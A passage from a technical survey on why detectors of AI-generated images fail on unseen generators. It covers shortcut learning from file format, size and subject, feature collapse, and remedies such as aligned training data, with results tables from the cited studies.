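Both weights start at 0. For a training fake with score s, each step of training on the cross-entropy loss changes them by

change in u = η · (1 − s) · 4

change in v = η · (1 − s) · 1

where η is the step size. Photographs affect only t, because both traces are 0 in them. The weight u therefore grows four times as fast as v. Say that u has reached 4 and v has reached 1. A training fake then gets 16 points from the source trace and 1 from the shared trace, against 0 for a photograph, and long training moves t to the midpoint, 8.5.

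| Image | Source trace | Shared trace | z | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 0 | 0 | −8.5 | 0.0002 |
| Training fake | 4 | 1 | 8.5 | 0.9998 |
| Fake from a closely related generator | 3 | 1 | 4.5 | 0.99 |
| Fake from an unrelated generator | 0 | 1 | −7.5 | 0.0006 |

The detector misses the unrelated fake even though it measures the shared trace. With weights u = 0 and v = 17, it would have caught that fake. Those weights give the training images exactly the same scores, and so the same loss, but training does not reach them because u grows faster from the start. By the time the training fakes score 0.9998, the factor (1 − s) has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.0002 and learning has almost stopped.

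A real CNN also has to learn what to measure, so it may never develop filters for a trace it does not need early in training.

Loss curves from actual detectors are consistent with this. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Orthogonal Subspace Decomposition for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, trained the CNN Xception on videos with swapped or altered faces. Within a few steps, its loss on the fakes was about a hundredth of its loss on the real images, probably because the fakes came from only four methods while the real images varied much more. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection*, saw the loss of a pretrained model fall to about 0.2 within about 100 steps. Adding slight random noise to its internal features kept the loss near 0.3 and improved detection of unseen generators. A fast drop in loss is evidence only that the network found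 an easy difference between real and fake images. The improvement from noise is better evidence that this difference was specific to the training source.

### The real class as a "sink"

Ojha, Li and Lee (2023), in *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, found the same behaviour in Wang and colleagues' ResNet-50, trained on ProGAN images with blurring and compression. They tested it on other GANs, diffusion models and the autoregressive model DALL·E Mini, and counted errors on real and fake images separately.

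| Test generator | Real images accepted | Fakes caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 98.6 | 62.9 | 80.8 |
| GauGAN | 99.4 | 59.1 | 79.3 |
| GLIDE | 99.6 | 9.3 | 54.4 |
| DALL·E Mini | 99.6 | 4.9 | 52.3 |
| ADM | 99.1 | 4.7 | 51.9 |
| Latent Diffusion | 99.6 | 3.1 | 51.3 |

On the diffusion models and DALL·E Mini, the detector labelled nearly everything real.

The researchers then compared the features in the network's last hidden layer for four sets of images: ProGAN fakes, the photographs used to train ProGAN, Latent Diffusion fakes, and photographs from the collection used to train Latent Diffusion. They plotted the features with t-SNE, a method that places similar points close together. The ProGAN fakes formed one tight cluster, and the other three sets mixed in a second, looser one. Ojha and colleagues call the real class a "sink class" because the network assigns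 to it any image that lacks the learned fake pattern. Cluster sizes in a t-SNE plot are unreliable, so the tightness of the fake cluster means little. The mixing of diffusion fakes with photographs is more informative, and the error rates support it.

One study looked for the pattern a CNN might learn by subtracting a blurred copy from each image and averaging the spectra of 2,000 images per source. CycleGAN and StarGAN images had a regular grid of peaks, while those from ADM and Latent Diffusion looked more like photographs. But Corvi and colleagues found strong peaks in Latent Diffusion images, so the diffusion models probably leave a different pattern rather than none.

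Zhang and colleagues' spectrum classifier, which Ojha and colleagues retrained on CycleGAN images, is an even clearer case. It detected at most 3.9% of the fakes in every test set except those from CycleGAN and StarGAN, whose images share the grid, and it labeled 99.6% of the real images as real.

Other experiments by Ojha and colleagues rule out some simpler explanations:

- The problem isn't peculiar to GANs. A detector trained on 400,000 Latent Diffusion images and as many photographs had a mean AP of only 60.2 on GAN images.
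- A larger network does not solve it. They trained every layer of CLIP, a model already trained on 400 million captioned web images, to detect ProGAN fakes. It caught 3.9% of the Latent Diffusion fakes and, over all 19 test sets, 23.0% of the fakes, compared with 30.2% for the ResNet-50.
- Adding one more source helps little. A detector trained on both ProGAN and Latent Diffusion did well on both but still failed on generators such as GLIDE.
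- The cut-off is only part of the trouble: with the best threshold for each test set, average accuracy rose from 64.7% to only 76.3%.

Not every detector labels an image real by default when it lacks the traces of the training fakes. Two networks that judge only small patches of an image mislabeled both real images and fakes. One of them accepted 68% of the real images and caught 69% of the fakes on average.

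Ojha and colleagues concluded that the features should come from a network not trained to separate real from fake, so they used a frozen CLIP model.

### Features that count towards "real"

A detector can miss a fake because it finds no trace of fakery that it recognizes, or because it finds something it associates with photographs. Ojha and colleagues' error rates do not distinguish between these two cases, but Rajan and Lee (2025) measured them separately in *Stay-Positive*.

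In a typical CNN, the last layer multiplies each feature h by a weight w and adds up the products. Many networks, including ResNet-50, set negative feature values to zero beforehand, so a feature can raise the total only if its weight is positive and lower it only if its weight is negative. The total therefore splits into two parts:

fake score = sum of w · h over the positive weights

real score = sum of w · h over the negative weights

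Rajan and Lee tested Corvi and colleagues' ResNet-50, which was trained on Latent Diffusion images and did badly on FLUX, a newer generator of the same family. They passed 3,000 photographs through each generator's encoder and decoder to produce two sets of fakes with the same content. The FLUX copies had lower fake scores than the Latent Diffusion copies, and their real scores were often stronger. Latent Diffusion's decoder reproduces fine detail such as small text poorly, so the detector had probably learned to treat such detail as a sign of a real photograph. FLUX reproduces that detail well.

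For example, suppose the two-trace detector also measures fine detail, which is 3 in photographs and 0 in training fakes, and training gives that measurement a weight of −3 and moves t to 4. A fake from a better generator, with a source trace of 2, a shared trace of 1 and fine detail of 3, gets z = 8 + 1 − 9 − 4 = −4 and is classified as real. Without the fine-detail measurement, and with t back at 8.5, the same fake gets z = 8 + 1 − 8.5 = 0.5 and is classified as fake.

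To remove the negative weights, Rajan and Lee freeze all the filters, restart the last layer from zero and retrain it on the same images, resetting any negative weight to zero after every step. This raised the detector's AP on FLUX from 57.3 to 99.3 and on aMUSEd, an autoregressive generator, from 89.2 to 99.8. A second ResNet-50, trained on copies of photographs made with Latent Diffusion's encoder and decoder, improved from 80.6 to 90.5 on FLUX. The retraining used no FLUX or aMUSEd images, so the frozen filters must already have responded to traces in them.

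In a separate test, Rajan and Lee compressed, resized or recoloured some of the fakes at random, which normally makes detection harder. The original detector's AP on FLUX rose from 57.3 to 74.6. This makes sense if the processing destroyed details that the detector had used as evidence of a photograph.

The remedy also helps detect photographs that an image generator has partly repainted. When half the pixels were repainted, the original detector had an AP of 6.1, close to the chance level of about 5 for a test with 300 fakes and 6,000 real images. The retrained version had an AP of 97.5.

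This remedy deliberately treats an image as real unless it contains a known fake trace. It can therefore work only on unseen generators that leave such a trace, and Rajan and Lee restrict their claims to generators of a known family. With the remedy, a ProGAN detector's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 75.6% on super-resolution, but fell from almost 100% to 86.8% on CRN and IMLE, whose "real" images are video game renderings that contain some patterns the detector associates with fakes.

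The retrained detector still gave enlarged photographs higher fake scores, because it had learned to associate enlargement with fakes. A network can also turn the absence of a real feature into a fake feature in an earlier layer, where Rajan and Lee's constraint has no effect. Some of the training photographs had been compressed as WEBP, and the original detectors often mistook WEBP-compressed fakes for photographs. Retraining the last layer reduced this error, but a detector trained without the WEBP photographs did even better.

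### Features that collapse into a few dimensions

Yan and colleagues attribute the failure on unfamiliar fakes to a loss of variety among a network's features. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. In the Xception detector trained on altered faces, two directions accounted for all the variation in the features. They argue that the network quickly fits the few fake patterns in its training set and keeps little other information that could help with an unfamiliar fake.

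Their remedy, Effort, starts from CLIP and limits how much training can change it. Each weight matrix W in the network equals a sum of simple matrices ordered by strength:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σₙuₙvₙᵀ

Effort freezes the strong terms, which presumably hold most of what CLIP learned from web images, and trains only the weakest ones. One penalty in the loss keeps the trained directions at right angles to the frozen ones, and another keeps the matrix's overall size the same. The best version trained one term per matrix, or 0.19 million of CLIP's 307 million parameters.

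The next table compares ways of training CLIP on ProGAN images. Accuracy is the mean over 19 test sets, one of which is ProGAN. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them.

| Training method | Directions needed for 90% of the variation | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Only a new final layer | 479 | 81.0 |
| All weights | 238 | 86.2 |
| LoRA | 304 | 93.0 |
| Effort | 316 | 95.2 |

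Among the three methods that change CLIP's features, accuracy rises with the number of directions. But the frozen model has the most directions and the lowest accuracy, so a network also has to learn something about fakes. The collapse may even be a symptom of training only to separate two classes, because that task needs just one direction and training on it does little to preserve the others.

The baseline is also in doubt. Yan and colleagues report 86.2% accuracy for CLIP with all weights trained, whereas Ojha and colleagues measured 60.6% for the same kind of model with the same training source and test generators. Training details can evidently change accuracy by more than the nine points between full training and Effort.

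### Features that still sort images by subject

In *When Detectors Forget Forensics*, Shuai, Fan and colleagues (2026) draw almost the opposite conclusion from similar experiments. They argue that a pretrained model keeps sorting images by what they show, even after it is trained to detect fakes. When the fake traces are weak or unfamiliar, its classification depends on the image's subject instead, which they call semantic fallback.

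The measure is the average similarity between features of the same person's face minus the average similarity between features of different people's faces. This gap would be near zero in a detector that responded only to fake traces. In CLIP's final layer, the gap on the training collection was 0.333 before training and 0.317 afterwards. On two unseen face collections it rose slightly, from 0.385 to 0.398 and from 0.392 to 0.413. This is good evidence that training leaves the features sorted by identity. The increases on unseen collections are too small to show that the problem gets worse there.

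A network can sort images by subject without using the subject to decide which are fake, so Shuai and colleagues also checked whether subject information was linked to errors. The detector misclassified images more often when their features lay mostly along CLIP's subject directions, and weakening those directions improved detection on unseen collections.

Their remedy estimates the main subject directions from a frozen copy of CLIP and subtracts them from the detector's features in the last four layers. They report that accuracy on generated images rose from 93.6% to 96.3%.

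Effort freezes the strongest directions in the weights inherited from CLIP, whereas Shuai and colleagues subtract the strongest directions from the features, yet both methods improve detection of unseen sources. A network could use what it has learned about a subject to assess whether a texture is plausible, and still detect fakes better if the subject itself does not directly affect the final classification.

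Semantic fallback is mainly a theory about large pretrained models, and the published measurements of it used images of faces. It doesn't easily explain why Wang and colleagues' ResNet-50 failed, because that model's training photographs and fakes showed the same 20 kinds of object.

### Training fakes that cover too little

Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Detectors Fail*, locate the problem in the training images. A generator run with ordinary prompts and default settings produces only some of the images it could make, and a detector learns the traces of that part. Their method, PROBE, searches for the rest in three steps:

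1. Train a detector on photographs and ordinary images from one generator.
2. Add a small trainable correction to the generator and adjust it until the detector tends to call its output real. A second term in the loss penalises images that drift too far from what the original generator would have drawn, because otherwise the pictures degrade.
3. Train the detector further on photographs, ordinary fakes and the new fakes.

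The new fakes lie close to the boundary between the classes, as Quan and colleagues' harder samples do, but they come from the generator itself rather than from edits to finished images.

With Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the only generator, PROBE raised the mean balanced accuracy of a ResNet-50 over seven benchmarks from 63.5% to 78.1%. More data alone does not explain the gain. On five of the benchmarks, the ResNet-50 averaged 62.9% without extra images, 67.5% with extra ordinary images from the same generator, 70.6% with fakes that had small adversarial changes to their pixels, and 76.0% with PROBE's images.

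The gain depends heavily on the test generator.

| Test generator | ResNet-50 (%) | With PROBE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 62.2 | 93.9 |
| FLUX | 55.0 | 76.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 64.7 | 82.9 |
| VQDM | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| GLIDE | 53.6 | 63.0 |
| ADM | 51.0 | 60.0 |
| BigGAN | 50.0 | 49.4 |
| DALL·E 2 | 49.0 | 48.3 |

The largest gains are on generators with a decoder like Stable Diffusion 1.4's. GLIDE, ADM, DALL·E 2 and BigGAN have no such decoder. PROBE therefore seems to teach the ResNet-50 to recognize more of the traces left by one family of generators, rather than a trace common to all fakes. VQDM is a partial exception, because it also has a decoder but the gain on it was less than ten points.

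PROBE did improve detection of GANs when the detector was DINOv2, a large pretrained vision model. The detector's accuracy on BigGAN rose from 85.1% to 96.0%. It had been trained on copies that Stable Diffusion 2.1 made of photographs, so both the network and the training data differed.

### Training on thousands of generators

The direct remedy for narrow training data is to collect fakes from many sources. *Community Forensics* contains 2.7 million images from 4,803 generators. Of these, 4,763 are diffusion models from Hugging Face that work on compressed images, with about 400 images from each. Another 19 are hand-picked generators, including GANs and diffusion models that work directly on pixels. The remaining 21 generators, 11 of them commercial, are reserved for testing.

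They trained each detector on 100,000 images and varied only how many generators supplied them, from 3 to 3,333. Every training generator was a diffusion model from the Hugging Face set, and they repeated each setting with 10 random selections. Performance rose steadily up to about 1,000 generators and then levelled off. It also rose on GANs and pixel-based diffusion models, although the training set contained neither.

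The variety of generator designs also matters. The 774,000 images from 19 hand-picked generators worked about as well for training as the 1.9 million images from 4,763 Hugging Face models, and combining the two sets worked better than using either alone.

The next table compares detectors trained on different collections and tested on the 21 unseen generators.

| Training collection | Generators of fakes | Accuracy (%) | Mean AP |
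|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1 (ProGAN) | 51.3 | 53.7 |
| RED140 | 140 | 56.2 | 76.4 |
| *GenImage* | 8 | 81.8 | 91.2 |
| *Community Forensics* | thousands | 89.2 | 98.7 |

RED140 contains 140 generators but only 140,000 images, and the detector trained on it did much worse than the one trained on *GenImage*'s eight generators. The number of generators in the training set therefore predicts performance poorly unless they resemble the ones in the test. Even the best detector misclassifies about one image in nine, which the researchers consider too many for critical uses.

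### How to tell the explanations apart

All of these explanations could be partly true, and an improvement from one remedy does not rule out the other explanations. A few experiments would distinguish between them better.

One test is to retrain only a detector's last layer, using images from a generator that it misses. If the detector then succeeds, its filters already responded to evidence that the images were fake, and only the last layer's weights were wrong. If it fails, those filters never developed. Rajan and Lee's result on FLUX is an example of the first outcome, which they got without using FLUX images. Running the same test on a ProGAN detector with diffusion images would show whether the sink class reflects missing filters or wrong last-layer weights.

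Another test is to repeat the PCA measurement while adding sources to the training set. If narrow data causes the collapse, the number of directions should rise with the number of generators. In *Community Forensics*, which used varied training data, training every layer of a pretrained network worked better than freezing the network, for both a CNN and CLIP. This indirectly supports the narrow-data explanation, because if full training alone caused the collapse, freezing should have worked better there too.

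Steered samples and extra generators also need to be compared using the same network and the same number of images. Cao and colleagues held the total number of new fakes constant and found that taking them from three generators instead of one raised the ResNet-50's accuracy from 78.1% to 80.2%. They did not include ordinary images from those three generators in this comparison, so we cannot tell from it how much the steering adds once the sources vary.

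A useful test for semantic fallback is a set of real and fake images with matching subjects. A detector that relies on the subject should make more errors on subjects missing from its training set, even when the generator is familiar. *Community Forensics* varied whether the real and fake training images had matching subjects and found only marginal differences, so the subject may matter little when the training set is large and varied.

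## When the detector learns file format, size or subject

A detector can fail on unseen sources because it learned the traces of one generator. It can also fail because its training photographs and fakes differ in ways unrelated to generation, such as file format, image size or subject. A detector that learns such a difference, known as a shortcut, scores higher on every test set that shares it and makes errors on files without it.

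### How a dataset labels its images by accident

The photographs in a dataset usually come from the web or from older collections, and cameras and websites have saved them as JPEG files in many sizes. Researchers usually make the fakes themselves, with a generator that outputs one fixed size, such as 512 by 512 pixels, and save them as PNG files, which keep every pixel exactly. A network can then classify the training set almost perfectly using only the file format or the image size.

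The problem predates image generators. Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues (2024), in *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection*, trace it to at least 2013, when researchers noticed that the forged and untouched pictures in a tampering dataset had different JPEG quality settings.

Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, compared six datasets of generated images and found JPEG photographs and PNG fakes in all of them. The photographs in Wang and colleagues' dataset, which was used to train CNNSpot, are now also stored as PNG files, but most were originally JPEGs, and converting them to PNG preserved the JPEG compression artifacts exactly.

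A detector can also learn to separate real from fake images by subject. If the photographs show everyday objects and the fakes come from prompts for portraits, it can treat a face as evidence of a fake. *GenImage* reduces this risk by using the category names of its photographs as prompts. The real and fake images may still differ in style, because Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION, a collection of web images, while the photographs come from ImageNet, a collection sorted by object.

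Guillaro and colleagues saw a sign that RINE, a detector based on CLIP, depends on subject. They tested it on two existing sets of DALL·E 3 images, one matched to photographs from RAISE and the other to photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. RINE's scores for the fakes fell on opposite sides of the threshold in the two sets. RAISE and COCO differ in more than subject, so this doesn't prove that subject was the cause.

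### How a CNN can read compression history

JPEG compression divides each frequency value of an 8-by-8 block by a step size and rounds the result. With the standard settings at quality 96, the step is 1 for the coarsest value and 8 for the finest, so the finest pattern disappears if it is weaker than about one grey level. An image saved directly as a PNG keeps that pattern.

The rounding marks the borders between blocks. Suppose that sixteen pixels in a row brighten evenly from 100 to 115, and that the compression is so strong that it keeps only the average of each block. The first eight pixels become 103.5 and the next eight become 111.5. Before compression, each pixel was 1 brighter than the one before it. Afterwards, the difference is 0 within each block and 8 at the border. Light compression leaves a much fainter version of the same pattern.

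A network such as ResNet-50 can detect this pattern as follows:

1. Filters in the first layers respond to differences between neighbouring pixels and remove the smooth content. The remainder is slightly different at block borders than inside blocks.
2. The network shrinks its maps by half several times, until neighbouring positions on a map are eight pixels apart in the image. If nobody has resized the image since its compression, all these positions lie at the same place relative to the block grid, so one filter can check every block in the same way.
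3. The network averages its responses over the whole image. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 4,096 blocks, and a difference far too faint to find in one block becomes clear in the average.
4. The last layer multiplies that average by a weight. If the training photographs are JPEGs and the fakes are not, training makes block marks count towards "real".

Cropping shifts the whole grid by the same amount, so the method still works. Resizing changes the grid's spacing and blurs it, but apparently leaves some evidence of compression. The ResNet-50 that Grommelt and colleagues tested still responded to compression, even though it shrinks its input to 224 by 224 pixels.

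### GenImage with matched formats and sizes

Grommelt and colleagues trained a separate ResNet-50 on each of the eight generators in *GenImage*, then compressed the test images, both photographs and fakes, at decreasing quality. Most of the photographs were already JPEGs of quality 96, so this compressed them a second time. At quality 95, which barely changes how a picture looks, mean accuracy over all combinations of training and test generator was 53.9%. Nearly all the errors were fakes that the detectors labelled real.

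Compression can also erase a generator's traces, so this result has two possible explanations. To tell them apart, the researchers started with uncompressed photographs of faces. The detector trained on Midjourney accepted 80.5% of these photographs as real. It accepted 94.8% after compression at quality 95 and all of them at quality 60. A photograph has no generator traces to lose, so the detector must have treated compression itself as evidence of a real image.

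Image size was a second shortcut. A typical ImageNet photograph is about 450 pixels wide and is shrunk to half its size before entering the network. A GLIDE image is 256 pixels wide and is shrunk only to seven eighths, so the strength of the marks left by resizing predicts the label. The detectors made the most errors on photographs close in size to their training fakes. The detector trained on BigGAN, whose images are 128 pixels wide, accepted most photographs as real but failed on those with a side of 100 to 150 pixels.

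The researchers then built matched training sets for the three generators with 512-pixel output:

- They kept only photographs with JPEG quality 96 and compressed the fakes to the same quality.
- They kept only photographs between 450 and 550 pixels on each side.
- They used equal numbers of photographs and fakes in each ImageNet category.

This cut each training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000, but accuracy rose for both the ResNet-50 and Swin-T, a small Swin Transformer. The table gives the average accuracy over the eight test generators, in percent.

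| Training generator | ResNet-50, original data | ResNet-50, matched data | Swin-T, original data | Swin-T, matched data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 71.3 | 83.4 | 74.9 | 86.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 72.2 | 83.9 | 74.1 | 85.9 |
| Wukong | 71.6 | 80.9 | 73.2 | 84.8 |

The gains came from transfer between dissimilar generators and reached 41 points in one case. Accuracy fell slightly between similar generators, and by about 7 points from Stable Diffusion to Wukong. The shared decoder therefore explains only part of the near-perfect transfer among these three generators on the original benchmark, because their shared image size also helped.

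Matching compression alone improved transfer only slightly, and most of the gain came after the researchers also matched size and category. They had expected the JPEG shortcut to help the detector on every *GenImage* generator, because all eight sets of fakes are PNGs. One explanation they offer is that diffusion models imitate the JPEG marks in their training photographs. The detector may then have learned to tell genuine JPEG marks from one generator's imitations, which does not transfer well.

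Compressing randomly chosen training images, as Wang and colleagues did for CNNSpot, only partly solves the problem. It makes the photographs and fakes more alike, but the photographs are then compressed twice and the fakes once, and a second compression leaves its own traces.

### Re-encoding one class can move the shortcut

An attempt to repair a dataset can introduce a new shortcut. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues found this with pictures from online shopping reviews. Their 169,751 photographs were WebP files because the website had converted them, and their 16,776 fakes, from ten generators, were JPEGs. The detector combined a pretrained vision model with 44 hand-designed measurements of frequency content and noise. Its area under the precision-recall curve (practically the same as AP) was 0.9999 on products it had not seen in training.

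The researchers then converted the fake test images to WebP, and AP fell to 0.7254. The scores of five public detectors changed by at most 0.07 on the same converted files, which suggests that conversion does not destroy the evidence in general. But those detectors were already weak on these images, so their scores had less room to fall.

For the first repair, the researchers converted the fake training images to WebP and retrained the detector. AP on converted test images rose to 0.9976, but the new detector caught only 24.7% of fakes in their original format and gave the median one a score of 0.0004. Only the fakes had passed through the researchers' own converter, so the detector now identified fakes by the marks the converter left.

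In the second repair, the researchers finished photographs and fakes the same way, resizing them to 1,200 pixels and converting them to WebP. They trained detectors with and without the 44 hand-designed measurements, three times each. The table shows the mean AP on files in the formats they arrived in. Guessing would give about 0.09, the share of fakes in the test.

| Detector | Only the training fakes converted | Both classes converted |
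|---|---|---|
| With the hand-designed measurements | 0.680 | 0.892 |
| Without them | 0.716 | 0.857 |

Converting real and fake images so that both had the same final processing raised average precision (AP) by 0.176 on average. The hand-designed measurements lowered AP before this conversion, when the detector could use compression to tell the classes apart, and raised it afterward. A feature that responds to compression is therefore harmful mainly when compression predicts the label.

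Treating all the files the same way does not erase the traces of their earlier processing. The 44 measurements alone still gave an AP of 0.71 on converted files, where guessing would give 0.25. The researchers also processed test images in eight different ways, from a single WebP conversion to strong JPEG compression. For a third of the images, the best detector's classification depended on the processing.

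### Swapping the formats of the two classes

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?*, tested many published detectors for format shortcuts at once. They took 150 real and 150 generated images from each of 24 test sets, 7,200 images in all, and made four versions of each image:

- the original file
- a JPEG of quality 75
- a WebP file of quality 80
- a copy put through three simulated rounds of reposting on social media

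Each of the four versions of the real images can be paired with each of the four versions of the fakes, which gives 16 pairings. For each pairing, the researchers averaged the AUC over the 24 test sets. In 12 pairings, the real and fake images are in different versions. These 12 form six couples, and the two pairings in a couple differ only in which version is used for the real images and which for the fakes. The "format gap" is the average change in AUC within these couples, in points on a scale of 0 to 100.

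A detector that relies on file format can score below 50 in this test. Suppose it gives an image one point for a genuine trace of generation and two points for being an uncompressed file, plus random variation with a standard deviation of 1.

| Real images | Fake images | Mean score, real | Mean score, fake | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed | Uncompressed | 0 | 3 | 98 |
| Compressed | Compressed | 0 | 1 | 76 |
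| Uncompressed | Compressed | 2 | 1 | 24 |

The pictures and the detector are the same in all three rows. An AUC of 24 means that the detector rates the photograph as more likely to be fake than the actual fake in 76% of pairs. A detector with no useful evidence would score near 50. To be wrong this often, the detector must be responding to a difference between the two groups but scoring it in the wrong direction. Lost traces alone cannot produce this result, because a fake without traces scores about the same as a photograph.

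The next table shows the results for ten trained detectors. UnivFD, by Ojha and colleagues, is a classifier on a frozen CLIP model. PROBE, by Cao and colleagues, is a version that uses DINOv2. SimplicityPrevails, by Zhou and colleagues, is a simple classifier trained on a newer pretrained model.

| Detector | Format gap | Mean AUC, 16 pairings | AUC, worst pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | 35.7 | 48.6 | 13.2 |
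| GAPL | 26.4 | 77.6 | 45.7 |
| UnivFD | 14.9 | 49.7 | 34.6 |
| AIDE | 13.3 | 69.3 | 57.1 |
| OmniAID | 12.7 | 89.0 | 70.3 |
| B-Free | 7.6 | 80.4 | 70.9 |
| DDA | 6.9 | 84.1 | 75.7 |
| PROBE | 5.7 | 87.4 | 81.5 |
| SimplicityPrevails | 3.0 | 92.1 | 88.6 |
| CuRe | 0.6 | 91.9 | 91.1 |

Eight of the ten detectors have a format gap of 5.7 points or more. In NPR's worst pairing of formats, the photograph had a higher fake score than the fake in about 87% of pairs. Xu and colleagues conclude that these detectors treat format as evidence, which is hard to dispute for NPR. A gap of 6 or 7 points supports that conclusion less strongly. Compressing the fakes can erase genuine traces of generation, which photographs don't have, and this alone makes the AUC depend on which class is compressed.

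Xu and colleagues also trained their own detectors, which makes the cause easier to identify. They adapted two large pretrained models on the Stable Diffusion 1.4 part of *GenImage*, where every photograph is a JPEG and every fake is a 512 by 512 pixel PNG. When trained on crops at the original resolution, the models detected only 1.2% and 7.8% of generated images saved as JPEGs. When trained on resized whole images, they detected 51.9% and 39.8%. Crops preserve compression marks that resizing weakens. Forensic researchers often prefer crops because they also preserve genuine traces of generation, so matching the file formats of real and fake images is more important when crops are used.

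The team then compressed each training fake with the JPEG settings of a randomly chosen training photograph. For a simple classifier on one frozen pretrained model, this cut the format gap from 18.2 to 8.9 points and raised the worst pairing from 57.5 to 77.1. Its mean AUC on the 24 ordinary test sets hardly changed, from 95.45 to 95.47, so the usual average had not revealed the problem. The same change reduced the format gaps of the two adapted models from 44.6 and 33.3 points to 35.2 and 22.2, so matching the JPEG settings did not remove everything they had learned about files.

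### Aligned training data

Careful selection can match real and fake images in format and size, but a generated kitchen will never show the same kitchen as a photograph. Aligned training data solves this because each fake is made from a photograph. The fake and its source then share their subject, layout and size, and ideally differ only in the generator's traces.

*Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images* (Sundara Rajan, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) makes fake training images by passing photographs through the encoder and decoder of Latent Diffusion, skipping the denoising steps. Each fake looks nearly identical to its photograph. Latent diffusion models use a decoder to produce every image, so a detector trained on these pairs should also recognise ordinary generated images.

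The ResNet-50 of Corvi and colleagues was trained on fakes that were all 256 pixels wide, while many of its photographs were larger. During training, a random crop from each image was resized to 256 pixels, which always enlarged the crops from fakes but often shrank those from large photographs. The detector learned to treat shrinking as a sign of a photograph, and its fake scores for Stable Diffusion images dropped sharply when those images were made slightly smaller.

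The aligned detectors used the same network and photographs, and much the same training. In one version, each photograph and its copy also appeared in the same training batch with identical crops. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions. The processed images had random compression, blurring, resizing and colour changes.

| Test images | Corvi and colleagues' detector | Aligned | Aligned, paired in each batch |
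|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, processed | 98.4 | 99.9 | 99.5 |
| Playground, original | 82.1 | 94.9 | 99.5 |
| Playground, processed | 24.3 | 61.3 | 76.4 |
| Midjourney, processed | 50.5 | 70.7 | 72.4 |
| Latent Consistency Model, processed | 58.3 | 90.1 | 91.1 |
| FLUX.1-dev, original | 3.2 | 9.6 | 25.9 |

None of the training images came from these generators. Alignment helped most on processed files, where a detector that relies on resizing marks makes errors. Most images from FLUX.1-dev, whose decoder uses a much larger compressed representation, still went undetected.

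Sundara Rajan and colleagues also replaced the training photographs with 100,000 abstract patterns drawn by small computer programs, and made the fakes by passing these patterns through an encoder and decoder. Although trained without photographs, the detector caught more than 95% of the unprocessed fakes from every generator in the main test. However, it correctly classified only about 85% of real images, compared with more than 99% for detectors trained on photographs. A network can therefore learn a decoder's traces from images of almost any subject, but it still needs real photographs to learn how much real images vary.

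### Adding the diffusion steps and new objects

B-Free, Guillaro and colleagues' method, includes the diffusion steps. It gives a photograph to a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 that repaints parts of pictures, without marking any part to repaint. The model regenerates the whole photograph with the same content, and the copy also has traces at coarser levels of detail than a plain reconstruction does. A further step replaces one object in the photograph with a generated one. These fakes have either the regenerated background or the original one.

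The researchers trained the same pretrained network on several kinds of fakes. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent, with the mean taken over seven generators and three social media collections.

| Training fakes | Mean | DALL·E 2 | FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated from a description of the photograph | 61.9 | 50.1 | 51.5 |
| Reconstructed by encoder and decoder | 80.7 | 52.2 | 64.0 |
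| Regenerated with diffusion steps | 81.4 | 58.1 | 59.4 |
| Regenerated, plus replaced objects | 92.2 | 77.8 | 87.5 |
| The same, with more varied objects and image processing | 96.4 | 95.7 | 92.3 |

Matching the subject through a description was not enough. Starting from the photograph itself added almost 19 points, and the diffusion steps alone added less than one point. The rest of the gain came from replacing objects and using stronger image processing, so alignment alone does not explain B-Free's high accuracy on unseen generators.

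### Matching fine detail and JPEG quality

Reconstructing photographs to make fakes can create a new difference between the real and fake classes. Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025) found in *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable* that the reconstructed copies contain more fine detail than the photographs, probably because JPEG compression had removed it from the photographs. SAFE, a detector that relies on fine detail, caught 93% of the copies, but far fewer after the researchers removed a small band of the highest frequencies.

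This can be true even though Nebioglu and colleagues found that an encoder and decoder weaken sensor noise. An uncompressed photograph has fine noise to lose, but a compressed one has already lost much of it, and the decoder adds its own detail in place of the lost noise.

The remedy, DDA, takes these steps:

1. Reconstruct the photograph with the encoder and decoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1.
2. Replace the copy's highest frequencies with those of the photograph.
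3. Blend the result with the photograph, using a random share of each, and label the blend fake.

DDA also compresses each copy at the same JPEG quality as its photograph. Its blended images resemble Quan and colleagues' harder samples for rendered images, except that the two pictures DDA blends match.

Chen and colleagues adapted DINOv2 twice with the same settings, once on plain reconstructions and once on DDA's images. On a version of *GenImage* whose fakes are JPEGs, using DDA's images raised mean balanced accuracy from 86.2% to 95.5%. On five newer generators, three of which were not pure diffusion models, it raised the share of fakes caught from 84.2% to 94.0%. On Chameleon, the in-the-wild set, balanced accuracy rose from 62.8% to 74.3%, which still leaves many errors.

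### The detector may learn the reconstructing generator

Aligned data removes accidental differences, but every fake in the training set comes from the same encoder and decoder. Xu and colleagues object that the detector then learns the traces of that generator. Reconstructions also differ from ordinary generated images because they start from a compressed real photograph instead of noise.

Chen and colleagues' comparison supports the objection. On their version of *GenImage*, the aligned ResNet-50 of Sundara Rajan and colleagues was 99.7% accurate on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 99.6% on Wukong, but only 52.4% on ADM and 50.6% on BigGAN, which have no such decoder. DINOv2 trained on plain reconstructions reached 82.7% on ADM and 89.4% on BigGAN. Its higher accuracy on these two generators is probably due largely to the large pretrained model, although the training photographs and settings also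 differed.

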